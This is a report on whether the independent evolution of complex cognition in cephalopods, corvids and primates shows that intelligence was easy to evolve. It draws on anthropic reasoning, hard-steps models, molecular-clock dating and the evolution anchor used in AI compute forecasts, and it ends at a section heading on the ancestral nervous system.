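# Independent evolution of complex cognition in cephalopods, corvids and primates as evidence on how hard intelligence was to evolve

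## Why other intelligent animals matter to the question

Like humans, other primates learn flexibly, solve unfamiliar problems and use tools. So do some animals only distantly related to primates, including corvids (crows, ravens, jays and magpies) and cephalopods (the group of molluscs that includes octopuses and cuttlefish). Complex cognition here means these abilities and memory, of the kind that experimenters have tested in apes, crows and octopuses. It does not include language or human-level intelligence. Human-level intelligence means the abilities that let a species build up technology over generations, and humans are the only surviving species that has them.

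Convergence occurs when a similar trait evolves separately in lineages whose last common ancestor (the most recent species from which both descend) lacked it. If complex cognition evolved this way, it is evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. Human existence is poor evidence on that question, because anyone who asks it already belongs to an intelligent species. Octopus intelligence avoids this problem, since humans could have existed without it.

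Of these animals, cephalopods are the most distantly related to humans. Octopuses and cuttlefish are related to clams and snails, and *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived more than half a billion years ago. Corvids are vertebrates, so they share much more of their evolutionary history with humans. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook without any training and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Primates are the standard of comparison because humans are primates, and parrots, elephants and dolphins are further cases. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted by Hoffmann, wrote of the cephalopods that "evolution built minds twice over", and counting birds separately would raise that to at least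 three times.

### The evolutionary argument for AI

These animals entered the debate about artificial intelligence early. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) observed that vertebrates and molluscs both include species that could be called intelligent, and that both descend from a simple animal with a primitive nerve net. His evidence was a mixture of experiments, films and anecdotes. In one film, an octopus faced a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probed the bowl for a long time, retreated to its lair several times, then came out, gripped the bowl and cork, and pulled. Moravec also credited crows with an intuitive sense of number up to seven, compared with three or four in people.

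From this Moravec concluded that intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed. He compared it to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before any engineer managed it. He thought AI mainly lacked computing power. Two years later, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) stated the inference behind the analogy, which is that if something evolved naturally, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult.

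*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a sceptical reply written within weeks, survives as a file under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. It called Moravec's speculation about a contest of wits between sperm whales and squid "far out". Its more serious objection was that there was no guarantee the ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. It also remarked that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on the lower levels, perhaps on single-celled life before sex. This remark separates the difficulty of getting to animals with nerves from the difficulty of getting from nerves to intelligence, a distinction the modern argument depends on. The comments do not address whether the human case is fair evidence.

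The philosopher Chalmers later summarized the argument in *The Singularity*, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. He concludes that they probably will.

Shulman and Bostrom describe two ways to read evolution's success in producing human intelligence. The first is that the problem is not very hard, so clever engineers should be able to solve it by whatever method they choose. The second is that engineers could copy evolution's method by simulating it on computers fast enough to match natural selection's efforts. The first reading requires some confidence in engineers, and the second requires an enormous amount of hardware. Both also assume that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, which the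 existence of humans does not by itself establish.

### Why human existence does not settle it

The fact that we evolved doesn't show that intelligence was easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom use two imaginary cases to explain why. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and evolution needs so much luck that it succeeds on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. In both cases, every civilisation that exists finds that it evolved. The observation "we evolved" therefore has probability one in both cases and isn't evidence for either.

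This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only places that produce observers get observed. How strong the objection is depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. The objection stands under the Self-Sampling Assumption, which says to reason as if one were drawn at random from the actual observers in one's reference class. The Self-Indication Assumption largely removes it by treating one's existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

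Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares the claim that sonar is not ridiculously hard to evolve with the same claim about intelligence. The claim about sonar is sensible because people could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so if sonar were fantastically unlikely, they would expect not to find any. The claim about intelligence is suspect because intelligent creatures will find intelligence on their planet however hard it was to evolve. An octopus that solves problems is like sonar in this respect, since human existence did not guarantee its presence. Moravec treated such animals as additional examples of what humans already exemplified, much as bats are another example of flight after birds, but they are much more valuable than that once this selection effect is taken into account.

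### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter applied the same kind of reasoning to biology in 1983, well before anyone applied it to AI. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) describe his argument in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's life. Carter saw no reason for the pace of evolution to depend on the lifetime of a star, so he would not have expected the two timescales to be so close. If intelligence typically evolved quickly, humans should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it typically takes far longer than a star lasts, then on the few planets where it evolves at all, it will tend to evolve late, as it did on Earth. Carter preferred the second explanation and concluded that observers like humans are rare.

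Carter attributed the delay to a small number of bottlenecks, or hard steps. A hard step here is an evolutionary change needed for human-level intelligence whose expected waiting time is longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time". An easy step happens at a roughly predictable time wherever its preconditions exist. Carter's first two candidates for hard steps were the origin of the genetic code and what he called the final breakthrough in cerebral development, presumably a change in the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line.

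In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed that a hard step in evolution must have happened only once in the history of life. Image-forming eyes fail that test. They evolved perhaps 40 times, and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that evolving them is not at all improbable. Repeated origins like these are fairly good evidence that a step wasn't hard. A single origin is harder to interpret, because a trait might be unique either because it was improbable or because the other lineages that had it died out. Mills and colleagues go further and propose a history with no hard steps, in which human origins had to wait for the Earth's surface to become hospitable to each new kind of life in turn. They don't claim to have refuted Carter, but their alternative is enough to show that a single origin is weak evidence of difficulty.

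Mills and colleagues found that the five most popular candidates for hard steps in evolution are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex (eukaryotic) cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Nearly the whole history of brains falls in the long gap between the last two. The evidence from octopuses and crows concerns that gap. It mostly supports the list's placing no hard step there, and it doesn't rule out any of the five candidates. It still matters because brains that learn evolved during this period.

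### What a lucky Earth would do to the evolution anchor

One well-known attempt to quantify the difficulty of building human-level AI is Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It gives several biology-based estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative AI system, one with an economic impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The highest, the evolution anchor, uses all the neural computation performed in evolution, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans, as an estimate of what human-level AI requires. The rationale is that human-designed search methods should be about as efficient as natural selection. Cotra doubted that this was the most appropriate estimate. It served mainly as an upper limit, and Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, call it a soft upper bound.

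If Earth was lucky, the estimate of the computation performed on it is too low to serve as a ceiling. Suppose that evolution, given a planet like Earth and the same amount of neural computation, reaches human-level intelligence one time in a thousand. Reaching it reliably would then take much more computation than Earth used, because most attempts would fail. Erdil argues in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* that the estimate should therefore be multiplied by the reciprocal of the probability that this much computation suffices. This factor, called the upward correction, is a thousand in the example. In the Hard Intelligence case it is 10^1000, which makes the estimate useless.

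One reply to Erdil was that making a thousand separate attempts and selecting the best is much less useful than running a single search a thousand times longer. If so, the correction should be smaller than the number of planets where intelligence could have evolved. Erdil agreed but thought this missed the main problem, which is that nobody knows that number, and in an infinite universe it could be arbitrarily large. Any correction that grows with that number, however slowly, has no upper limit.

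The question matters less for forecasting AI than it did then. In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt judged that the biological anchors had become less informative over the previous two years, because people could extrapolate from the progress of actual AI systems. But how lucky evolution was is still a question in its own right, and the evolution anchor is still a convenient way to express the answer as a number.

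The best answer Erdil reported hearing was that fairly high intelligence evolved independently in octopuses, birds and humans. On this view, neurons may have been hard to evolve, but the repeated evolution of intelligence after that suggests it didn't need much luck. He called this an okay answer but was not fully convinced.

### The argument from other animals

Spelled out, that answer has four premises and a conclusion:

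1. Observers need only one success in evolving intelligence, and it has to be in their own line of descent.
2. Complex cognition arose in several lines.
3. Those lines evolved it independently of one another after early nervous systems appeared.
4. What arose in the other lines is relevantly like the precursor from which human-level intelligence developed.
5. So the stages between early nervous systems and complex cognition held no rare hard step.

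Suppose that, starting from early nervous systems, the chance of complex cognition ever arising outside the observers' own line were one in a million. Because of the selection effect, observers would still find that it had evolved among their own ancestors, since they could not exist otherwise. But the selection effect does not explain complex cognition in octopuses, so finding it there would be a one-in-a-million surprise. Since octopuses exist, the chance was probably higher than that.

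Each premise depends on a different kind of evidence. Premise 1 draws on probability theory and the debate over selection effects, which bear on whether the existence of observers guarantees exactly one origin of intelligence and how much a second origin should change our estimate of how hard intelligence was to evolve. Premise 2, that complex cognition arose in several lineages, rests on behavioural experiments that have to distinguish flexible problem-solving from inherited routines and ordinary training. Film of an octopus handling a cork can't establish that difference. Fossils and statistical comparisons of many living species then help show how many lineages evolved complex cognition, and when.

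Independence (premise 3) is a question about ancestry and genomes, and eyes, the standard example of convergence, show how the premise can fail. The eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies differ widely in anatomy, yet Shulman and Bostrom note that all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, such as *PAX6*, which the common ancestor already had. Biologists call it deep homology when traits that otherwise evolved separately use the same inherited genes or cell types. The same could be true of intelligence. If an obscure mechanism in that wormlike ancestor was both essential to later brains and very unlikely to evolve, then octopuses, crows and humans all benefited from the same lucky event, and their intelligence should count as closer to one independent success than three.

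Testing whether animal cognition resembles the precursor of human intelligence (premise 4) requires evidence from brain anatomy and cell types as well as behaviour. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of chess programs, which beat people at chess using methods that are hard to extend to other tasks. An octopus brain might similarly be good at what octopuses do but unable to evolve broader intelligence.

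These last two requirements conflict somewhat. The more distantly an animal is related to humans, the more confident we can be that it evolved its abilities separately, but the less confident that its brain works in a way that could have led to a human one. Octopuses are a strong case of independent evolution but a poor model of the human precursor. Chimpanzees resemble that precursor closely because they inherited most of what it had, so they add hardly any evidence as a separate success. Corvids fall somewhere between, so they may be the most useful animals in the comparison.

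Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion covers only part of the evolution of human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, so reaching that point could have taken any amount of luck. No other species has reached human level, so a hard step could also lie between a crow's abilities and a person's. Shulman lists three possibilities that animal intelligence leaves open: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once there are nervous systems; getting from a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to a human was a hard step; or the ancestral nervous system was a lucky development that was unusually easy to extend.

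Evidence from other animals can change our estimate of how hard intelligence was to evolve even if we don't know which step was hard. Shulman and Bostrom note that the total credence that it was hard is the sum of the credences in each way it could have been hard. Ruling out some of those ways lowers the total, by an amount that depends on where one thought the difficulty lay. Learning about octopuses should make someone who suspected the step from nerve nets to flexible learning much less confident that intelligence was hard to evolve, but it should hardly affect someone who suspected the last few million years of human ancestry.

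## What repeated origins can show in theory

How much octopuses should change anyone's mind about how easily intelligence evolves depends partly on a dispute about what probabilities someone may infer from the fact that they exist. The two main positions lead to very different estimates of how easily intelligence evolves, but they treat evidence like octopuses in the same way, so we can work out what repeated origins can show without settling the dispute.

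### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom gives the standard wording of both positions. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people treat themselves as random draws from all the actual observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves as belonging to, such as humans or all intelligent beings. SSA does not specify which group to use. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that one's own existence is evidence that favours, other things being equal, hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do.

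Dennis Dieks proposed the second rule in 1992, according to GreaterWrong's online reference entry *Self-Indication Assumption*. The entry uses "Self-Indication Assumption" (SIA) to mean both rules combined, as do Shulman and Bostrom, and this report does the same from here on. To apply SIA, one multiplies each possible world's ordinary probability by the number of observers there whose situation is indistinguishable from one's own, then rescales the results to total one.

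Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a case they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into any other room. You know all this, and then you discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely until you learn your room number, because everyone who exists is in your position either way. The number is then evidence. On heads you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, and on tails the chance was 10 in 1,000, or 1%. So:

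P(heads | first ten rooms) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101

Under SIA, you should start by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails puts 100 times as many people in your situation. Your room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, as before, so you end up thinking the two are equally likely.

The room number therefore has the same evidential weight under SSA and SIA. The rules differ only on the fact of existing, which is no evidence under SSA and 100 to 1 evidence under SIA. In the debate about evolution, the fact that we evolved corresponds to the fact of existing, and the evidence from the octopus corresponds to the room number.

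Even in this simple case, SSA's answer depends awkwardly on the choice of reference class. If the class contains only people who already know they are in the first ten rooms, the room number is no evidence and the answer goes back to one half. SIA's answer is the same for every reasonably broad class, because a larger class raises a hypothesis's probability by exactly as much as it lowers the chance of being you within it. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, objects that the choice of class reflects an ethical judgement if it reflects anything, so it shouldn't affect beliefs about facts.

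### Why SIA favours easy evolution

Suppose someone is equally confident in Non-hard Intelligence and in Hard Intelligence, under which intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets. Under SIA, they should become roughly 10^1000 times as confident in the first as in the second, because the first implies roughly 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that other evidence could do little to offset this. Even if fossils and all other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a person using SIA should still gladly risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting against it.

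The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses on which more observers would see what we see, which is a planet where intelligence arrived late and a sky with no sign of anyone else. If intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, fewer civilisations would see this, so SIA doesn't favour the easiest evolution imaginable. If advanced civilisations can run simulated people, most observers with our experiences might be simulations. Their number would depend mainly on how much material civilisations had claimed for computing, and a fairly small number of civilisations could claim most of it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows human-level intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not extremely rare.

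Shulman gives an example that makes the rule look natural. A radio show flips a coin and calls one number from the phone directory on heads or 100 numbers on tails. If your phone rings, tails is much more likely. Under SIA, existing is evidence in the same way as getting the call. Bostrom rejects comparisons of this kind because you can notice that your phone hasn't rung, but you could never have learned that you didn't exist. He thinks you should regard yourself as a sample from the observers who actually exist, rather than from all the observers who might have existed.

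The best-known objection to the self-indication assumption (SIA) is Bostrom's case of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two equally plausible theories of the universe, one with a trillion trillion observers and the other with a trillion times as many. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, since SIA already makes the second theory about a trillion times more likely. If the choice is between a finite universe and an infinite one with infinitely many observers, SIA makes the infinite one certain. Bostrom thinks nobody should be able to settle that by reasoning alone.

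Defenders of SIA answer that rejecting it is worse. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, relies on the doomsday argument, which is the coin toss on a larger scale. Suppose humanity will have either 100 billion or 100 quadrillion members, and you are among the first 100 billion. Being that early is certain if the total is smaller and has a one-in-a-million chance if it is larger, so under SSA alone you get million-to-one evidence that humanity will end early. SIA favours the larger total by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. In the paper's starker version, a device will destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. If humanity would otherwise have an enormous future, someone who rejects SIA should expect the generator to pick 47. Bostrom thinks there are other ways to resist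 the doomsday argument.

One theory can imply more observers than another because it implies a larger universe or because it implies a higher density of observers. Neal thinks SIA's preference for theories with more observers is doubtful in the first case but reasonable in the second. The difficulty of evolving intelligence falls under the second case because it affects the density of observers.

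He imagines that a few intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star, whether or not it has planets. On one theory, Earth-like planets can form anywhere in the galaxy, and on a rival theory they can form only in a small fraction *f* of it. The beings in our Sun would have existed on either theory, so for them, finding people on Earth is ordinary evidence that multiplies the odds of the restrictive theory by *f*. They can learn from finding humans in the same way that we can learn from finding octopuses. They have the same information as we do, so we should presumably agree with their conclusion, which is the one SIA gives.

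This argument is good but not decisive. Neal shows that people and star-beings who use SSA alone will also agree if they all include both kinds of being in the reference class. Their shared conclusion then depends on how many star-beings there are, though that number should be irrelevant. He also grants that some unease may remain when the factor is a trillion rather than ten or a hundred.

Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA) already has a nearly complete case that intelligence was fairly easy to evolve, before considering the comparative evidence. That evidence matters most to people who don't accept SIA.

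### What convergence adds under SSA

Under SSA, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily, but other facts about life on Earth can be. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers and that it exists on all of them. Bats and dolphins have it on Earth, which is 100 times as likely if it exists on all such planets. By the same calculation as for the room number, you should now favour that hypothesis by 100 to 1.

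Shulman makes a similar comparison by treating Earth as a random draw from planets with civilisations, though under SSA proper he would draw an individual observer. Bostrom also considers this shortcut and finds that it gives the same results unless some kinds of evolutionary history tend to produce more populous civilisations than others.

Put this way, it isn't obvious that one needs a special rule for observers. One can ask how often a planet with observers, such as Earth, would also have octopuses if complex cognition were easy to evolve and how often if it were hard, then update in the usual way. *Antropocentric Bias* supports this view by modifying a standard thought experiment in which three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand receive them in a later one. Someone holding an emerald has to guess which century it is, and the later one is the better bet. The paper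 replaces the people with green balls from a small group and a large one. A ball of unknown origin is still more likely to have come from the large group, so the inference works without any observers in the example.

Neal also wants to do without both rules, but he conditions on everything a person remembers and asks how probable it is that someone with exactly those memories exists anywhere. This is more probable when there are more observers, so in a universe of moderate size he gets the same answers as SIA. Agreeing to condition on the evidence therefore doesn't end the dispute, because people can disagree about whether their own existence is part of that evidence. The dispute doesn't affect the evidence from the octopus, which shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the same factor on all these views.

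The selection effect also needs a very large universe. Bostrom notes that our existence counts against a hypothesis on which there would probably be no observers anywhere. The physicist Don Page (2007) estimates in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* that the observable universe probably has no more than 10^24 planets. If there were no other planets, Hard Intelligence would predict a universe without observers, and our existence would refute it even without SIA. Hard Intelligence is tenable only if the universe extends enormously further than we can see. That is a serious possibility, since inflationary cosmology favours an infinite universe, as Neal notes.

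Page also says that only steps off our own ancestral line can be argued to be probable, and only for planets where everything up to the branching point has already happened. He suggests looking at what octopuses have evolved since our last common ancestor with them.

Complex cognition was presumably required for human-level intelligence, so its evolution in lineages other than ours bears on how hard humans were to evolve. Echolocation provides no such evidence, because human-level intelligence didn't require it.

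### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 30 animal lineages besides our own each have an independent chance *p* of reaching complex cognition. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^30, which is about 0.60 if *p* is 0.03 and about 0.00003 if *p* is one in a million. Finding at least one such lineage therefore favours the higher value of *p* by about 20,000 to 1. The calculation excludes the human lineage because we could not make it unless our own lineage had succeeded.

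A third hypothesis is that the last common ancestor of all these lineages had a trait that almost never evolves, and that every lineage that inherited it then had a 0.03 chance of reaching complex cognition. Very few planets would then ever have observers. But any observers would share the trait's ancestry with their planet's other lineages, so they would find another clever lineage with probability 0.60, the same as if complex cognition were easy to evolve from the start.

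Suppose someone using SSA starts with a credence of 0.4 that evolution was easy throughout, 0.4 that there was a hard step after the ancestor, and 0.2 that the ancestor was rare. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling so the results sum to 1, gives the values in the last column.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of at least one other success | Product | Posterior |
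|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy throughout | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Hard after the ancestor | 0.4 | 0.00003 | 0.000012 | 0.00003 |
| Rare ancestor | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Convergence nearly rules out the hypothesis that intelligence required a hard step after the common ancestor. It doesn't change the odds between the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily and the hypothesis that the ancestor itself was rare, which remain two to one.

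This is why the 20,000 to 1 ratio can mislead. The total credence that complex cognition was hard to reach, in either way, has fallen only from 0.6 to 0.33, so the evidence against that broader claim is just 3 to 1. Shulman reaches a similar conclusion about the real evidence. He thinks it should shift our credences under SSA, but not by an extreme factor, so much still depends on our starting credences.

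How much repeated origins should change someone's view can depend heavily on their prior credences. Two people might both give easy evolution a credence of only 0.1. If the first gives 0.8 to a hard step after the ancestor and 0.1 to a rare ancestor, learning about octopuses should raise their credence in easy evolution to about 0.5. If the second gives 0.1 to the hard step and 0.8 to the rare ancestor, their credence in easy evolution should rise only to about 0.11.

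SIA would also count against the rare-ancestor hypothesis. If the enabling trait appeared on one planet in a million, SIA would divide that hypothesis's odds by a million, leaving it with a probability of about one in two million in the example. Under SSA, no number of clever animals descended from that ancestor could reduce the odds like this.

The example may also overstate the evidence because it uses such an extreme version of "hard". If *p* were one in a thousand, the probability that at least one other lineage would succeed would be 0.03, and the ratio in favour of *p* = 0.03 would be about 20 to 1. One repeated origin is therefore strong evidence that intelligence did not need extreme luck, but only fair evidence that it did not need moderate luck.

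### Lineages that are not independent

Real lineages share genes, environments and long stretches of ancestry, so three clever lineages might really amount to one success. In the example, at least three independent successes would favour *p* = 0.03 over one in a million by about 15 trillion to 1. If all three resulted from one shared event after the ancestor, the ratio would be closer to the 20,000 to 1 for a single success. Treating them as independent would then greatly overstate the evidence, but either ratio is enough to reject the one-in-a-million hypothesis. The timing of the shared event matters more than this overcount.

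Suppose that the rare enabling trait arose in early vertebrates, after their line had split from the one leading to octopuses. Suppose also that 20 of the 30 lineages are vertebrates with the trait, each with a 0.03 chance of success, and the other 10 are invertebrates without it, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The probability that at least one vertebrate lineage succeeds is then 0.46, the same as if evolution had been easy for all 30 lineages, so a crow is no evidence against this hypothesis. The probability that at least one invertebrate lineage succeeds is 0.26 if evolution was easy and 0.00001 if the trait was necessary, so an octopus counts against the vertebrate hypothesis by about 26,000 to 1. Each animal is evidence only about the steps since its line split from ours, so no number of crows could count against a hypothesis that places the rare step in early vertebrates.

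*Paleontological Tests* (2007) argues that human-like intelligence is not a convergent feature of evolution, and stresses how much supposedly independent lineages have in common. Before the lineages that evolved eyes diverged, their shared ancestors had spent some 3,500 million years evolving the biochemistry for detecting light, so the lineages were separate for only a small part of their history. This is a strong objection to the claim that eyes or clever animals would be common on other planets, but a much weaker one to the claim that they were easy to evolve from that shared ancestor, which is the most that convergence can support.

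The same work objects to how people choose which lineages to count. To represent evolution fairly, each lineage should be a group of a standard kind, such as an order or a class, not one picked because its brains grew. The choice matters because even a very improbable outcome becomes likely with enough attempts. If the one-in-a-million chance applied separately to each of a million species, at least one would succeed with probability 0.63, so a single clever species would be no surprise. But a planet like Earth would then usually produce complex cognition, so it wouldn't be hard to evolve in the sense that matters here. The evolution anchor counts the neural computation of all animals, so the relevant probability is that complex cognition evolves somewhere among them.

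The argument would fail completely if observers could evolve only on planets that had other clever animals, perhaps as competitors or predators, because the selection effect would then guarantee those animals too. It is hard to see how the evolution of apes could have depended on octopuses in this way.

### Doubtful successes

So far the example has assumed that we can always recognise complex cognition. Suppose instead that, even if no other lineage had evolved the relevant kind, there would be a 10% chance that one of them would appear to have it. That lineage might have a set of inherited tricks, or be clever in a way that could never lead any further, like the chess programs in the earlier comparison.

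The chance of seeing at least one *apparent* success is then 0.64 if evolution was easy and 0.10 if there was a hard step after the ancestor. The ratio drops from 20,000 to about 6. With the same priors, the probability of a hard step is 0.09 instead of 0.00003. If the chance of a misleading case is 1%, the ratio is about 60 and the probability of a hard step is 0.011.

Doubts like these matter far more than the exact value of *p*. If there is a 10% chance of finding a misleading case, one apparent success can favour easy evolution by at most 10 to 1, however small *p* would be if intelligence were hard to evolve. Better experiments on a few species can therefore add more than refining the probability theory.

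A second species that appears to have evolved complex cognition strengthens the evidence if any errors in assessing the two species are independent. For example, if each has a 10% chance of being wrongly credited with complex cognition, the chance that both are is 1%. But if the tests for complex cognition are too easy or measure the wrong thing, the same error affects every species that passes them, and adding more species doesn't correct it.

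### Luck shared by the whole planet

Some luck doesn't depend on ancestry. Shulman and Bostrom point out that Earth's geology, the arrangement of the planets around the Sun and even physical law might be exceptionally good for evolving intelligence, and convergence wouldn't reveal it because every lineage on Earth, including octopuses, shared these advantages. The same goes for a climate that happened to stay stable for long enough.

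Convergence on one planet can't show how common the right conditions are. Suppose that a fraction *c* of planets with animals have those conditions, that each lineage on those planets has a 0.03 chance of reaching complex cognition, and that lineages elsewhere have none. Our own lineage then succeeds with probability *c* × 0.03. Our lineage and at least one of the other 30 both succeed with probability *c* × 0.03 × 0.60. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that another lineage succeeds, given that ours did. The *c* cancels out, so this chance is 0.60 whether planets with the right conditions are common or one in a trillion.

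Luck is easier to test when it is more local. If an asteroid impact helped mammals and birds by removing their competitors on land, then apes and crows both benefited, and we could learn little from their two successes about how lucky that was. Octopuses live in the sea and might not have benefited in the same way. Their success would then be some evidence that intelligence didn't need the impact, although a large enough impact would affect the sea as well.

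*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that Earth's own history can't show how lucky the planet was. The record of past catastrophes comes from a planet where observers eventually evolved, so selection has either erased or heavily skewed what one could learn from it. A record with few catastrophes might mean that they are rare on such planets, or only that nobody is left to study the planets where they are common. The paper concludes that local records can't establish how much catastrophes matter to evolution in general. It also rejects using their apparently fortunate pattern on Earth to support the "rare Earth" hypothesis, on which planets suited to complex life are very uncommon. Evidence from other planetary systems would be more useful.

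For someone estimating how many planets have intelligent life, a rare climate is as serious an obstacle as a rare mutation. A rare climate matters less for the upward correction to the evolution anchor, because that correction concerns how often evolution succeeds on a planet like Earth with the same amount of neural computation. Shulman and Bostrom likewise think that geology and an absence of meteor impacts are relatively unlikely to correspond to real problems for AI designers. They find it somewhat less implausible that early neurons have an extraordinarily difficult design.

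## Ancestry and genomes: how independent the lineages are

An animal is evidence only about the evolutionary steps since its lineage split from ours, so it matters when the split happened and how much of a brain the last common ancestor had. Biologists know both fairly well for the split between birds and mammals, but still argue about both for octopuses.

| Pair | Last common ancestor (million years ago) | What the ancestor already had | What a separate success tests |
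|---|---|---|---|
| Human and octopus | About 570, or as early as about 690 | Neurons, and possibly a small brain | Nearly everything from simple nervous systems to complex cognition |
| Human and crow | About 320, perhaps more than 350 | A vertebrate brain with a pallium | The growth and reorganisation of the pallium |
| Human and elephant | About 80 to 100 | A small mammalian brain with a layered neocortex | The enlargement of the neocortex |
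| Human and macaque monkey | About 25 to 30 | A primate brain with densely packed cortical neurons | Only what apes and monkeys have each added since |

The pallium, the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain, forms the neocortex in mammals and other structures in birds. All reptiles, birds and mammals have one (Lancaster 2024, *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*), so the crow and human lineages both started with it. The higher date for the split between these lineages comes from clawed footprints in Australian rock about 355 million years old, which John Long and colleagues described in 2025. If an early relative of reptiles made the footprints, the lineages had already split by then.

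The number of separate successes depends on which step is being counted. Crows, elephants and primates each enlarged an inherited pallium, so crows and elephants are two successes outside our own line for that step. For the much longer step from a worm to a vertebrate brain, all three count as a single success, and the octopus is the only other case in the table.

Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein describe five transitions in the evolution of cognition, which *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) lists as networks of neurons, centralised nervous systems, recurrence, lamination and reflection. Roughly, recurrence means that signals loop back to earlier stages of processing, lamination means that several such loops run side by side, and reflection means that a brain can reorganise its own processing. Octopuses are evidence about every transition from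 centralisation onwards if the human–octopus ancestor had only a scattered net of neurons, but only from recurrence onwards if it already had a brain. They can't be evidence about the first transition in either case, because the ancestor had neurons.

### When the human–octopus ancestor lived

Molecular clocks estimate when two lineages split from the genetic differences that have built up since. These differences give only relative ages, so researchers need fossils to convert them into years. Minimum ages are easy to set, because a lineage must be at least as old as its oldest fossil. Maximum ages are harder to set, because researchers have to find rocks that lack a group's fossils but should contain them if the group existed when the rocks formed.

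In *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024) took their most important maximum ages from two Chinese deposits, Lantian and Weng'an. Both preserve soft algae in fine detail but contain no definite animals, and recent work had redated them to about 602 and 587 million years old, much younger than previously thought. Using these limits, the study estimated that bilaterians (animals with two-sided bodies, including humans and octopuses) originated 578 to 568 million years ago, and that the human and octopus lines split at about the same time or slightly later. *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence* (2026) fits this younger timescale, since it confines the early history of sponges to the Ediacaran period, which began 635 million years ago.

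Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (October 2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, tested whether the lack of animal fossils at Weng'an is evidence that animals had not yet evolved. They studied the Kheseen deposit in Mongolia, which has similar microfossils in a similar state of preservation. It formed between about 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed, but it has no definite animal fossils either. A deposit of this type can therefore lack fossils of animals that were alive at the time. Using older deposits to set the maximum age instead, they estimated that bilaterians are about 667 to 692 million years old, with an uncertainty of 26 to 41 million years on each figure.

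Their results also show how much these dates depend on the maximum age chosen. A maximum of about 830 million years for animals as a whole gave an estimate of 791 million. Maximums of 791, 751 and 590 million gave 772, 746 and 590 million. Each estimate is at or not far below its maximum, which suggests that the genetic data do little to constrain it. The Kheseen fossils are a good reason to distrust the youngest maximum, but they don't show that the older ones are right. Chemical traces of sponges in rocks more than 635 million years old would favour an early origin, though Carlisle and colleagues point out that other researchers have questioned them.

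The case for independence hardly depends on this dispute, and depends much more on which traits the common ancestor had. On either timescale, the split came before any large-brained animal appears in the fossil record, and octopuses and humans have evolved separately for well over 500 million years.

### What the ancestor had for a nervous system

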